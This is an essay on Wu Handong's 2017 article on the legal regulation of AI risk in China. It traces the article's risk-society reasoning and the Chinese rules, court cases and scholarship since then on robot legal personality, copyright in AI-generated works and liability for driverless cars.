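# Wu Handong's 2017 article on the legal regulation of AI risk in China

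## The article, its author and the debate of 2017

"人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制" (Institutional Arrangements and Legal Regulation in the Age of AI) is an article by the Chinese legal scholar Wu Handong on how law should respond to artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared in 2017 in 法律科学 (Science of Law), the law journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an. China had no statute specifically on AI at the time, and academics were only starting to write about the subject in large numbers.

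Wu argues in turn that AI is a source of social risk, that it unsettles several fields of existing law at once, and that China needs a response based on safety, ethical norms, technical controls and law together. The article is therefore mainly a proposal for building institutions and only partly an analysis of existing rules.

### An intellectual property lawyer on risk

Wu is a professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in Wuhan and one of China's leading scholars of intellectual property, the field that covers copyright, patents, trademarks and related rights. The programme of the Nanhu Forum on Intellectual Property (知识产权南湖论坛, 2023) lists him as a senior professor, chair of the university's academic committee, honorary director of its intellectual property research centre and the first keynote speaker. The heads of the national intellectual property office and the national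 copyright bureau were due to give opening addresses, so his audience includes the people who run the system he writes about.

An article Wu had published five years earlier best explains why an intellectual property scholar would write about the dangers of AI. In *知识产权的制度风险与法律控制* (Institutional Risk and Legal Control in Intellectual Property), Wu (2012) applied the idea of the risk society to his own subject. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck first set out this idea in 1986, arguing that modern societies produce, through their own technology and decisions, the dangers they must then manage. Wu argued that intellectual property law is an achievement of civilisation and also a possible source of danger.

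Wu described two mechanisms. The first is the decision to adopt the law at all. On Wu's account, developing countries took over high standards of protection under outside pressure, without the gradual development that richer countries had enjoyed, and ended up with rules that people routinely break. The second is the technology that the law protects. To be patented, an invention must be new, inventive and useful. Applicants do not have to show where its genetic material came from, and its possible effects on people or the environment are not part of the test. Wu complained that the patent system confidently grants patents on gene technology but cannot deal with the risks of that technology. He saw a similar problem online, where the digital locks that copyright law supports may also keep the public from information it has a fair claim to use.

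This helps explain the later move to AI. Patent and copyright law reward people for making new technology, so a specialist in them meets each new technology early, when someone claims a right in it. A specialist who also believes that the reward helps create the danger has a strong reason to address that danger himself.

The 2012 article also contains much of the remedy. Wu wanted to combine legal control with what he called technical regulation, in which he included legal norms, policy and ethical rules. He wanted regulation to begin at the research stage and to put prevention before repair. He thought the people who create a technology, assess it or make policy for it should all bear responsibility, because Beck had warned of an "organised irresponsibility" in which no one answers for the result. Wu also asked for disclosure of technical information and public participation in decisions.

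The risks Wu named in 2012 were cultural, ecological, genetic and online, ranging from the dominance of American television to genetically modified food. AI was not among them. Such a broad notion of risk can cover AI with little adjustment, which is convenient but also a weakness, because it gives no particular reason to think that AI resembles gene technology more than television.

Wu also came to AI through copyright, since machines were beginning to write and compose. He returned to that problem in *人工智慧生成作品的著作權法之問* (Questions for Copyright Law from AI-Generated Works), where he divided the process into data input, machine learning and output, and asked how the law should treat each.

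### What an article of this kind is for

Wu's article belongs to a type common in Chinese law journals, in which the author describes a social change, shows that existing law does not fit it, and recommends institutions. Much other legal scholarship, in China and elsewhere, works out what a statute or a line of judgments requires. Wu wrote partly for legislators and officials, as the phrase "institutional arrangements" in the title shows.

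Introducing three articles on AI, from legal philosophy, economic law and criminal law, one journal's editors wrote that they had commissioned them to offer advice and suggestions for the healthy development of the field. Zhang Shouwen (2019), a Peking University professor, wrote the economic law article, *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制* (Economic Law Regulation of the Development of the AI Industry). Zhang's method is typical. He asks what good and harm the industry may do, then goes through the state's available tools (planning, taxation, finance, competition law, consumer protection) and recommends using them to different degrees on different activities. Ma Changshan (2018) proposed broader changes in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* (Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet). Ma thought that existing law could no longer cover or explain what was happening, and called for new legal values, regulation through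 code and built-in mechanisms of risk control.

The sharpest critic of this genre is the criminal law scholar Liu Yanhong. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (A Critique of the Anti-Intellectual Turn in AI Legal Research, 2019), she objected that writers on AI were presenting questions of policy and technology as questions of legal theory, and had abandoned the interpretation of existing law. The objection has some merit. An author who recommends institutions need not show how a judge should decide an actual case, and can be vague about cost, who will enforce the rule, and whether the danger is real. But in 2017 there was very little Chinese law on AI to interpret, and someone had to suggest what it might contain.

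Scholars have since gone much further in addressing the legislature. By 2024 groups of academics had drafted model statutes, and according to an editors' note to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法* (AI Law), these drafts were helping to make faster legislation the mainstream academic view. Proposals for a dedicated AI law still appear. Wang (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (Rebuilding the Purpose of AI Legislation around Trust), proposes that such a law should aim to build trust. Wu's article is an early example of this work. Unlike purely interpretive scholarship, it can be judged by whether the state later put in place anything like what he recommended.

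### Persons, things and two kinds of rule

The debate involves three legal ideas. The first is the civil subject (民事主体), which in Chinese private law means a person or organisation that can hold rights and bear duties in its own name. In March 2017 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which recognise three kinds: natural persons (human beings), legal persons (such as companies), and organisations without legal personality (such as partnerships) that may still act in their own name. An AI system is none of these. It is something that people own or use, so anyone it injures has to find a human being or an organisation to hold liable.

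Legal personality is the status of being a subject of rights and duties rather than a thing, and it does not depend on being human. A company has no body or mind, yet the law lets it own a factory, sign contracts and be sued, because this is useful to the people behind it. The example of the company made it possible to ask seriously whether a legislature might give a machine the same status. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (On the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots), treated this as the first legal problem of AI. Sun considered early AI still a tool, and thought a robot would need autonomous consciousness and the ability to express an intention before it could qualify for legal personality.

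The remaining idea is the difference between enforceable law and ethical norms. As Sun explains, legal rules are definite and predictable, so people and firms can learn in advance what they must and must not do, and the law can also steer them with incentives and compel them by force. Ethical norms here are rules of conduct for those who design, make and use AI that are not themselves enforceable law. A code may tell engineers to build robots that a person can always switch off. An engineer who ignores it may lose the respect of colleagues, or a job, but no court will award damages for breach of the code alone. Such norms are quicker to make and change than law, since a professional body can write a code in months and revise it when the technology changes. A legislature can also turn a norm into law once it is clear that the norm works.

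### The year 2017

The general public came to the subject through the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Around the New Year of 2017, a newer version playing online under the name Master won sixty games in a row against leading professionals. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, in all three games of a match in Wuzhen. Go is a Chinese game with great cultural prestige, so the defeats made a stronger impression than any advance in, say, machine translation could have. Zhang Min and Li Qian (2018), in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* (Safety Risks of AI Applications and Their Legal Control), noted that people were calling 2017 the first year of AI.

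Press comment mixed excitement with worry, and called for regulation before there was much agreement on what to regulate. Early in the year *人工智能会统治世界吗* (Will AI Rule the World?), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, moved quickly from the Go results to jobs, and warned that self-driving cars would put China's 2.6 million taxi drivers at risk of unemployment. In March a commentary in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报, 2017) called an independent and complete legal system for AI imperative. It asked for a clear test of whether AI could be a legal subject, separate rights and duties for developers, operators and users, and protection of personal data. Oddly, the same passage treated law that governs AI and computer programs that imitate legal reasoning as one project.

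The government gave its answer in July, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. This 2017 Development Plan is above all an industrial strategy, meant to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is a policy document and creates no rights that a citizen could take to court. But the State Council also described AI as a disruptive technology that might change employment, strain law and social ethics and infringe privacy, and it set a timetable for rules alongside the one for industry:

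| By | Goal for law and ethics |
|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | A first system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies, with the capacity to assess and control AI safety |
| 2030 | A more complete system of the same kind |

The Plan calls for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, for a system to trace faults and hold people accountable, and for early safety rules on self-driving vehicles and service robots. It also calls for a code of conduct for those who design AI products. Legal scholars particularly noticed its statement that the state should clarify the "legal subject" of AI and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. This can mean that the law should settle which people answer for an AI system, or that the system itself might become a legal subject, so advocates of robot personality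 could cite it in their favour.

Political backing continued after the Plan. According to *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo in October 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and called for laws, institutions and ethics to ensure this.

The best-known foreign precedent by then was a European Parliament resolution on civil law rules for robotics, adopted on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, so the resolution asked the European Commission to propose some. It asked the Commission to consider several solutions for damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also asked the Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a special legal status under which at least the most sophisticated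 autonomous robots would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. An annex proposed a code of ethical conduct for robotics engineers, based on doing good, avoiding harm, respecting human autonomy and distributing benefits fairly.

Within about six months, a foreign parliament and the Chinese government had each put legal status and ethical codes on the agenda, and many Chinese legal scholars responded. According to Liu, criminal law scholarship on AI grew explosively from 2017, perhaps because of the policy signal in the Plan. Liu doubted that this work had taken a rational direction.

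## AI as a social risk, and the rules Wu proposed

Wu's article, published in the fifth issue of *Science of Law* for 2017, is nine pages long. It identifies the danger, surveys several fields of law and proposes a remedy, so each step is brief. His 2012 article on intellectual property provides much of the missing reasoning, because it uses the same theory and at one point nearly the same words. It shows how Wu thinks about dangerous technology in general, but not what he decided about AI.

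### Where the danger comes from

Wu starts from Beck's claim that the typical dangers of modern life come from human decisions. Unlike a flood, a machine that injures people exists because somebody designed it, paid for it and allowed its sale, and the injured can ask those people to account for it. Wu traces the risk of AI to "technical-economic" decisions and to the technology that the law protects. He gave almost the same account of intellectual property in 2012, but also listed legal decisions.

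In 2012 Wu wrote that people misuse technology either because they know too little or because they expect bad effects and go ahead anyway, for political or commercial reasons. Both could happen with a care robot that lifts an old man out of bed, reminds him to take his medicine and talks to him (the example is not Wu's). The engineers may not foresee what the robot will learn in a particular flat, or the company may cut testing short because a competitor is about to launch.

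Zhang and Li mention a real case in which an educational robot known as Xiao Pang ("Little Fatty") smashed a display stand and hurt someone at a technology fair in China. The organisers blamed a member of staff for operating it wrongly, but an official of the Chinese Institute of Electronics said more generally that firms were hurrying service robots to market and that safety design was their weak point. Hurrying robots to market in this way is what Wu means by a technical-economic decision.

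The argument about protected technology is weaker. A robot's maker may hold a patent on its arm and copyright in its software. These rights help fund the robot, so in Wu's view the law shares in the risk. But a patent only lets its owner stop others from making the invention. Product safety law governs whether the robot is safe to sell, and a patent office that tested robots for safety would be doing another agency's job and would probably do it badly. The argument does support a narrower point, that a state that encourages a technology with exclusive rights and public money should also plan for its consequences.

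Wu identifies three features of AI risk: it comes with the benefits (共生性), it belongs to its era (时代性), and it is global (全球性). The link with benefits matters most for regulation. The robot records the old man's habits so that it can help him, but a burglar could use the same record to learn when he is asleep. Removing that danger would also remove some of the help, so a ban is seldom right, and the law has to deal with the risk for as long as people use the machine.

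The claim that the risk belongs to its era adds less. Wu had explained in 2012 that "risk society" sums up a problem of the present age, rather than naming a historical period or a stage that a particular country reaches. For AI, this means that law made for earlier machines may no longer fit, but a lawyer still has to show this field by field.

The risk is global, but Wu's remedy is mainly a task for the Chinese state. A company in Shenzhen may build a robot around a model that another firm trained on data from many countries, and then sell it in Germany. International rules might help, but they could favour rich countries. Wu made that complaint about the international rules on intellectual property in 2012.

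Wu also leaves out much of Beck's suspicion of institutions. According to Wu's 2012 summary, Beck thought that the leading economic, legal and political institutions of Western societies help to produce risks and then help to hide the truth about them. Wu hands the problem back to legislators and officials, which anyone who shares Beck's view should hesitate to do. He saw part of the difficulty, writing in the 2012 article that whoever makes a decision must answer for it, governments above all, but he did not name a body that could hold a government accountable.

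### Safety, ethics and control

Wu proposes making safety the leading legal value, setting ethical norms ahead of legislation, and controlling risk by technical and legal means. A legal value here is a purpose that guides lawmakers in choosing between possible rules. Wu regards AI as both a great invention and a great risk, so he puts safety first without calling for development to stop. For example, a lawmaker considering a care robot would ask whether it could hurt its elderly user before asking how many the industry could sell.

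Zhang and Li cite Wu for the principle that legal rules should guard against even a trivial source of danger or an unlikely disaster. In 2012 Wu credited a very similar sentence to Beck, about law pursuing every detail of risks that are "technically manageable", however small or improbable. Zhang and Li's wording omits that condition, which broadens the principle. Under either wording, a manufacturer who knows that the robot's grip sometimes fails on wet skin should repair it, even if the failure is rare. Under the broader one, the law should also guard against dangers that nobody knows how to control, and the only sure protection against those is not to build the machine.

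The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. It can refer to protecting an old man from a fall or a government from disorder, so a scholar and an official can both put 安全 first while having quite different dangers in mind.

Wu next proposes ethical norms, which he wants to precede and guide legislation. For the care robot, the designers might promise that it will never pose as a human, the manufacturer that a relative can always switch it off, and the nursing home that it will not become a resident's only company. A legislature would struggle to write the last promise into law before anyone had seen how residents and robots get on, which is a good reason to start with ethics.

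In 2012 Wu distinguished legal liability from moral responsibility, which only public criticism enforces, and he thought that some misuse of technology would fall under moral responsibility alone. Ethical norms are weakest in such cases. A careless company will ignore the norms and avoid the cost of following them, which careful companies bear, and the public may never learn enough about how the careless company's robot works to criticise it. If legislators wait to see whether the norms work, that company also has more time before the law restricts it.

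The remaining part is risk control, which works both before and after harm. Wu partly described it in 2012, when he called for laws that could restrict or forbid the research, use and spread of a technology and punish those who broke the rules. For the robot, control before harm would include a limit on the force of its arm, tests before sale and a log of everything it does. If it still dropped the old man, the nursing home would have to stop using it, investigators would read the log, the manufacturer would correct every robot of the same model, and somebody would pay compensation.

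In 2012, Wu argued that assessors and policymakers, as well as creators, should be liable for harm. If a robot's arm injured someone in a nursing home, the laboratory that approved the arm and the officials who allowed the robot into nursing homes would be liable along with the manufacturer. None of them could shift all the blame to the others. But officials who are held responsible for every approval that turns out badly, and never for a refusal, will tend to refuse permission.

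Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, has since criticized this whole way of thinking. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (From Two-Step Control to Four-Step Avoidance), Weng (2025) argues that existing research controls the process and then the result, but pays too little attention to who creates the risk or how a result will affect later generations. Using the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor, Weng calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and systems with spare capacity to absorb errors. Weng is criticizing the field in general. The call for thresholds applies to Wu, but the complaint about who creates the risk does not, because his 2012 article said a good deal about that.

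### How much risk justifies a rule

The principle that Zhang and Li take from Wu sets no threshold for how likely a disaster must be to justify a rule. Almost everything useful has some small chance of causing a disaster. If any chance is enough, the principle justifies a rule about everything, and legislators would have no basis in it for deciding which rule to make first.

A rule that covers every small danger also leaves out the dangers of going without the technology. Suppose a care robot drops a patient ten times in every hundred thousand lifts, and tired human carers do so twenty times. A legislator who considers only the robot might ban it to prevent ten drops, but there would be twenty if human carers did the lifting instead. The robot should be compared with what would happen without it, which in many homes is no help at all, because there is nobody to do the lifting. Wu's own view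 that risk and benefit come together should lead to this comparison, but the rule does not require it.

The case for precaution is much stronger where harm would be irreversible or where nobody can estimate its probability. In those cases a regulator cannot wait to learn from accidents, and a technology is easier to control before it has spread. Beck had such dangers in mind, including nuclear power. Falls of care robots, by contrast, are frequent enough to count, have limited effects, and provide information that can improve the next design, so a legislator can reasonably accept some of them. A theory of risk that treats both kinds alike will lead to rules that are too strict for care robots or too lax for nuclear reactors.

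The 2012 article partly answers the question of who decides, through the disclosure and public participation that Wu called technical democracy. It does not settle what happens when engineers think a robot is safe but the public fears it, or the reverse. It also names no agency. This was a practical problem for AI in 2017, because a talking medical robot could concern the health, industry and internet authorities at once.

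Calling safety the leading value does not resolve its conflicts with innovation either. The more sensible reading is that safety counts for more than innovation, but then someone has to decide how much more. If the ranking instead means that no gain in innovation can justify a loss of safety, nobody could sell the robot. Later writers have moved away from the ranking. In the 2024 symposium by Yang and colleagues, the opening contribution makes equal weight for safety and development the core aim of an AI law. Equal weight is no easier to apply to a particular robot, although it is a reminder to the regulator that delay has drawbacks too.

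### Risk control without tiers

Wu takes a risk-control approach, proposing values, norms and controls for AI as a whole. He does not propose tiered regulation, which would place heavier duties on more dangerous classes of AI systems.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits a few practices, such as exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways that cause serious harm. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires some others to be open about being AI, and leaves most alone. A care robot whose software controls the safety of a medical device may count as high-risk, with duties of testing, record-keeping and human oversight. If a robot only chats with an elderly person, its manufacturer may have to do little more than make clear that it is not a person. The classes are disputable, but a manufacturer can look up which one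 a product belongs to.

The idea of regulating AI in tiers had appeared in Chinese scholarship by 2018, when Zhang and Li, who cite Wu on safety, proposed three. Companies would be free to use AI in most fields, would need official approval in restricted ones, and could not use it at all in a forbidden class that included autonomous weapons. Their treatment of companion robots shows how hard it is to separate these classes. They write that giving some emotion to robots for children and old people endangers nobody, but soon afterwards they place emotional AI for lonely people and autistic children in the restricted class, so the same companion robot could be either free to use or restricted.

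*中國人工智能立法* (AI Legislation in China), a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀 (Twenty-First Century), makes a related objection to laws that work from a list of risks. It argues that people who fear biased algorithms, lost jobs and machines out of control all at once come to treat AI as one uniform thing, and overlook differences in stage, ability and setting. The objection applies fairly well to Wu's diagnosis but less well to his remedy, because ethical norms and technical controls can differ between professions or products even where the general principle is the same.

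### What China has built since

Many of the rules China has made since 2017 resemble parts of Wu's proposal, but the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them. The 2017 Development Plan had already called for ethical norms, safety assessment and, later, laws, so officials carrying it out would have arrived at much the same list without reading him.

China did issue ethical norms early. In 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight governance principles, including safety and control, and shared responsibility among developers, users and people affected by AI. In September 2021 the same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which apply to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. Under these norms, people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. This approach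 closely resembles the second part of Wu's proposal, ethics ahead of legislation, and it has the weakness already described, since the norms carry no penalties of their own.

Science and technology ethics review gives ethics more force. In *Ethics for AI*, Tao Fuwu, chief legal officer of the facial recognition company Cloudwalk, describes the government's March 2022 opinions as the first national guiding document on the subject. Tao adds that several statutes already contained provisions on technological ethics, so ethical guidance did not always come before law.

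In 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published draft measures specifically for AI. Zhu Yue (2025), a legal scholar at Tongji University, explains how they would work in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (Science and Technology Ethics in the Age of AI). Universities, hospitals and companies would be responsible for ethics in their own organisations and, where they have the means, would set up committees with technical, ethical and legal members. Reviews would cover fairness, control, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications. Outside experts would carry out a second review of any highly autonomous decision system used where safety or health is at risk, which might include a robot that decides by itself when to lift a patient.

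This combines Wu's ethical norms with his control before harm. Zhu contrasts it with the AI Act, which ranks law above ethics and requires no ethics review, and sees the Chinese approach as a possible model for other countries. One drawback is that an ethics committee's approval becomes a kind of licence, and a company that needs it may care more about the paperwork than about the patient. The second check is also a modest form of tiering, which Wu did not propose.

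The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are the closest match to Wu's proposal for controls before and after harm. If the robot uses a generative model to talk, and the service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. A provider who finds illegal content must stop producing it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

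However, some of the dangers the measures address are political. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and 安全 (safety or security) here includes the security of the state. In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, MERICS, a German research institute on China, urges European policymakers to treat the Chinese government's language on AI ethics with great caution, given its use of AI for surveillance. The measures also depart from Wu by giving development and security equal weight, and they promise supervision by class and grade.

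The April 2026 measures on human-like interactive services come closest to addressing the care robot. They cover AI that imitates a human personality and forms emotional ties with users. In its December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed that providers should remind users that they are not talking to a person, watch for signs of dependence, and have a person take over when a user speaks of suicide. Providers should also help old people name an emergency contact, and should not imitate an old person's relatives. The final rules may differ from the draft on these points, but the approach resembles all three parts of Wu's remedy. It aims at safety, turns an ethical worry about deception into a legal duty, and includes measures for both before and after a crisis. The proposals are also far more specific than any that a general principle of safety could have produced,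 because the drafters began with one kind of product and asked what goes wrong with it.

China still has no general AI law. Delegates to the National People's Congress proposed bills on AI in 2018, 2019 and 2021, but the legislature treated the subject as a matter for research. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI, strengthening risk assessment and safety supervision, and supporting research and computing power. This puts Wu's combination of measures in a single article, but in such general terms that many other authors could recognise their own proposals in it. According to the essay in 二十一世紀, China had committed by June 2026 to moving from research to drafting.

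## Five legal problems the article raises, and how the law stands now

Wu's survey of existing law covers the status of robots, copyright, liability for harm, privacy and work. Chinese courts and legislators have since had to deal with all five problems, and have settled more of them than one might expect in a country without a general AI law.

### Can a robot be a civil subject?

Suppose a household robot detects that the rice is running low and orders forty kilos instead of four. The shop delivers and asks for payment. A contract needs two parties who can each express an intention, and nobody in the house intended to buy forty kilos. A robot that merely passed on an order would be no more a party to the contract than a telephone is, but this one chose the shop, the brand and the amount, so the comparison fits less well. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, keeps the three kinds of civil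 subject from the General Provisions, and a robot is still not one of them.

Wu doubts that a robot should become a legal person. Shi Guanbin (2019) sets out the argument in *人工智能民事主体资格论* (On AI as a Civil Subject). A robot is not alive, so it is not a natural person. A company is not alive either, but it is a body of human beings with an independent will. A robot has no people in it and lacks the mind and spirit (心性 and 灵性) that they would bring, so it is questionable whether the law should treat it as a fictional person. Wu reportedly limited this conclusion to robots that people or organisations control.

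The contrast with a company works less well for some other legal persons. A Chinese foundation is a fund of money set aside for a purpose, with no members or shareholders, yet the Civil Code makes it a legal person. People still run it, though, and a court that orders it to pay can rely on them to obey. Human control is therefore a better argument for Wu's conclusion than the idea that a legal person is a body of people. As long as somebody controls a robot, a court can give orders to that person and gains little by giving them to the robot.

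Wu's answer would not cover a stronger AI that nobody controlled, but giving such a robot rights and duties would be hard to justify, since no court could be sure that it would pay its debts. If the real obstacle is the lack of a mind, the legislature would need a way to tell whether a machine had one, and Wu's argument includes no test. The two grounds can also conflict, because a machine that could think but did whatever its owner told it would have a mind but still be under human control.

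In a case that the Hangzhou Internet Court publicised in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university and then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The user sued the company that ran the chatbot. The court held that an AI system is not a civil subject and cannot express an intention of its own, and that the promise did not bind the company.

The household with the rice is in a weaker position than the company because it sent its robot to shop, and the E-Commerce Law of 2019 binds a party who uses an automated system to make a contract. The company had not set up its chatbot to give away money. Existing law has proved broad enough to cover both situations, and no Chinese statute gives a machine legal personality.

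### Who owns an AI-generated work?

When a person types a few lines and an AI model generates a picture good enough to sell, the picture may have no author under Chinese copyright law. The law protects original intellectual achievements, and the author is the natural person who creates the work or, in some cases, an organisation that directs the work and takes responsibility for it. The person who typed the lines drew nothing, the company behind the model never saw the picture, and the model cannot own anything. If none of them is the author, anyone may copy the picture.

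Shi reports that Wu, in a 2018 article with two colleagues, called such content a work created by a machine and, in substance, the joint intellectual product of a human and a machine. This fits his view of personality, since only the human partner can hold the right. But that partner might be the developer, the owner or the user, among others. *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (On Copyright Protection for the Creations of Intelligent Robots) (Shi, 2018) prefers the owner, just as fruit belongs to the owner of the tree. It makes exceptions where a contract provides otherwise or where the owner has lent the robot to someone specifically to create with it. British law gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the necessary arrangements for it.

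A Chinese court dealt with a simpler version of the problem in the 1990s. At a 2020 seminar hosted by Wu's research centre, the legal scholar Mei Shuwen recalled a dispute over a design for the fortieth anniversary of the Ningxia region. A painter had sketched the design by hand, and a company had assembled the final image on a computer and claimed the copyright. According to Li Yimeng and Zheng Zhicong (2020) in *聚焦人工智能产业，加强知识产权保护* (Focusing on the AI Industry, Strengthening Intellectual Property Protection), the court said that a machine could not compete with a person for copyright. The question was easier to answer because the painter had already made the important choices.

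Feilin, a law firm, used a legal database to produce a report on litigation in the film industry, and sued the internet company Baidu after an article based on the report appeared on Baidu's platform. In April 2019 the Beijing Internet Court found some originality in how the automatic report selected and analysed data, but held that a written work must come from a natural person. Feilin still won a small sum because its staff had written the article's text themselves.

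Eight months later a court in Shenzhen gave copyright protection to a stock market report by Dreamwriter, a program belonging to the technology company Tencent. The program wrote the report in about two minutes with nobody involved, but Tencent's staff had already chosen the data, the templates and the conditions that would trigger it. The judges took those choices into account, treated the report as Tencent's own work and awarded the company 1,500 yuan. The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile, because Feilin had used somebody else's software with its ordinary settings, while Tencent's staff had shaped the program's output in advance.

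Generative models raised the question of whether an ordinary user can be the author of what a model produces. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided a case about a picture of a young woman that a user had made with the image model Stable Diffusion. The user had chosen prompts and set parameters, then adjusted both until satisfied with the results. A blogger published the picture with a poem, without permission and without the user's watermark. The court held that the picture was a work and the user was its author, and awarded the user 500 yuan.

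The court treated the user as the only possible creator of the picture because the model, unlike an artist working for a client, has no will of its own. This was its answer to the objection that a client who describes a painting to an artist, and sends back three drafts, does not become the painter. Wu's refusal to treat the machine as a legal subject therefore strengthens the user's claim, but only by ruling out another creator. Later courts have concentrated on the separate question of whether the user did enough to create the picture.

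| Court | What the user did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changshu, Jiangsu | Revised prompts in Midjourney, an image generator, and edited the picture of a heart-shaped balloon in Photoshop | Protected, 10,000 yuan |
| Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu | Entered short prompts in Midjourney for a butterfly-shaped children's chair; could not reproduce the picture or show how it had developed | Not protected |
| Beijing Internet Court, 2025 | Claimed a picture of a cat-themed pendant, but offered only a later reconstruction of how it was made | Not protected |

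A user who wants copyright now has to keep drafts and settings, which professionals may do but casual users will not. The requirement also reverses an older argument against protection. According to Shi's 2018 article, opponents said that a machine given the same material always returns the same result, and so calculates without creating. Current image models usually return something different each time, and the user in Zhangjiagang lost partly because they could not reproduce the picture.

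Zhang Xinbao and Bian Long (2024), in *人工智能生成内容的著作权保护研究* (Copyright Protection for AI-Generated Content), support this case-by-case approach. While lawyers still disagree, they want courts to be cautious about finding that third parties have infringed copyright in AI-generated content, and to keep damages low. The sums awarded so far suggest that judges agree, although 500 yuan hardly makes it worthwhile for a user to sue.

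Wu's later article on copyright in AI-generated works also covers training, so it concerns the writers and artists whose works were used to train the model as well as the person who typed the prompt. Ding (2024), in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, argues that ownership of the output should depend on the rules for training. If AI companies may train on protected works for free, the output should belong to the public, with some protection against unfair competition; if they may not, the companies should receive economic rights in it. This proposal is attractive, but it gives little weight to the work of a user who spends a week on a single picture.

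At the 2020 seminar, Liu Youhua of Xiangtan University suggested a statutory licence for training, under which companies could use works without permission but would have to pay. He feared that free use would mostly benefit large internet firms. Chinese law has no such licence. The courts have been more willing to act on AI output. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for producing pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero. *人工智能的法律探究* (A Legal Inquiry into AI, 2024), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, counts the decision among the first Chinese rulings on AI.

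Judges have extended the old law on ownership to cover users who can prove they contributed to the result. These rulings do not bind other courts as precedent. Payment for training also remains an open question.

### Who pays when a driverless car hits someone?

A self-driving taxi fails to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. One company built the car, another wrote its software, and a taxi firm owns it. The passenger was reading in the back. Responsibility under traffic law starts with the driver, but this car has no driver.

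In Wu's view, a machine is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable for damages. If a legislature disagreed and made the car a legal person, the car would still need money before the injured woman could collect any, and that money would come from the same companies. Shi notes that even scholars who favour legal personality for robots do not seem to propose it as the solution for driverless cars. The principle of shared responsibility that Wu set out in 2012 does not specify how much each party should pay.

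The woman would naturally sue the producer first. Under the Civil Code, the producer of a defective product is liable without fault, so she need not show that anyone at the company was careless. She must still show that the car had a defect and that the defect caused her injury. A system trained on millions of miles of driving may misjudge one shape in one light without any identifiable mistake in its code. The Product Quality Law also excuses a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science available when the product went on sale. That excuse is especially hard to apply to a car whose behaviour changes with each software update, because it is unclear which sale or release should count.

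Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020), in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* (AI Damage, the Traditional Tort Law and a Legislative Response), would make the AI's designer liable alongside the producer, again without requiring fault. They would also reverse the burden of proof, so the designer would have to show that the design was sound. This helps the woman, since only the designer has the records. Critics of heavier product liability reply that it will discourage companies from bringing self-driving technology to market, and some of them would rather make manufacturers buy insurance. Insurance pays the victim sooner, but premiums still have to reflect who causes accidents, so it mostly postpones the argument about fault.

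An accident victim can identify a car's owner more easily than find a defect in the car. National law requires the vehicle's compulsory insurance to pay first, and makes the motor vehicle's side bear up to ten per cent of a pedestrian's remaining loss even when it is not at fault. Shenzhen went further in 2022 with the first Chinese local regulation devoted to intelligent vehicles. If a fully driverless car is to blame for an accident, its owner or manager compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the maker or seller if a defect was the cause. When the car is a taxi, the victim deals with the taxi firm, which has lawyers and a contract with the manufacturer and can pursue the dispute over the software itself. This is probably the most sensible arrangement any Chinese legislature has produced on the subject, although a family that owned such a car would be much less able to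 pursue a claim against its manufacturer.

The user matters most when the car drives itself only some of the time. At Level 3 on the industry's automation scale, the system drives under set conditions and asks a human to take over when it cannot handle the situation. One proposal that Shi describes holds the driver liable for ignoring such a request, and the manufacturer liable if the system should have made one and did not. This clear rule is harder to apply in practice, because a driver who has been watching a film needs several seconds to understand the road, and a request two seconds before a crash is not much better than none. The question became practical in December 2025, when the government approved two Level 3 models for use on certain roads.

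Zhang Shouwen (2021), in *无人驾驶的制度环境及其优化* (The Institutional Environment for Driverless Vehicles), criticized China for relying too much on policy and too little on law to govern these vehicles. Local legislatures have partly addressed this, including Beijing's, whose regulation took effect in April 2025. But a 2021 draft revision of the national traffic law only required the authorities to determine the responsibility of the driver and the system's developer "according to law", so how the two would share it remains uncertain.

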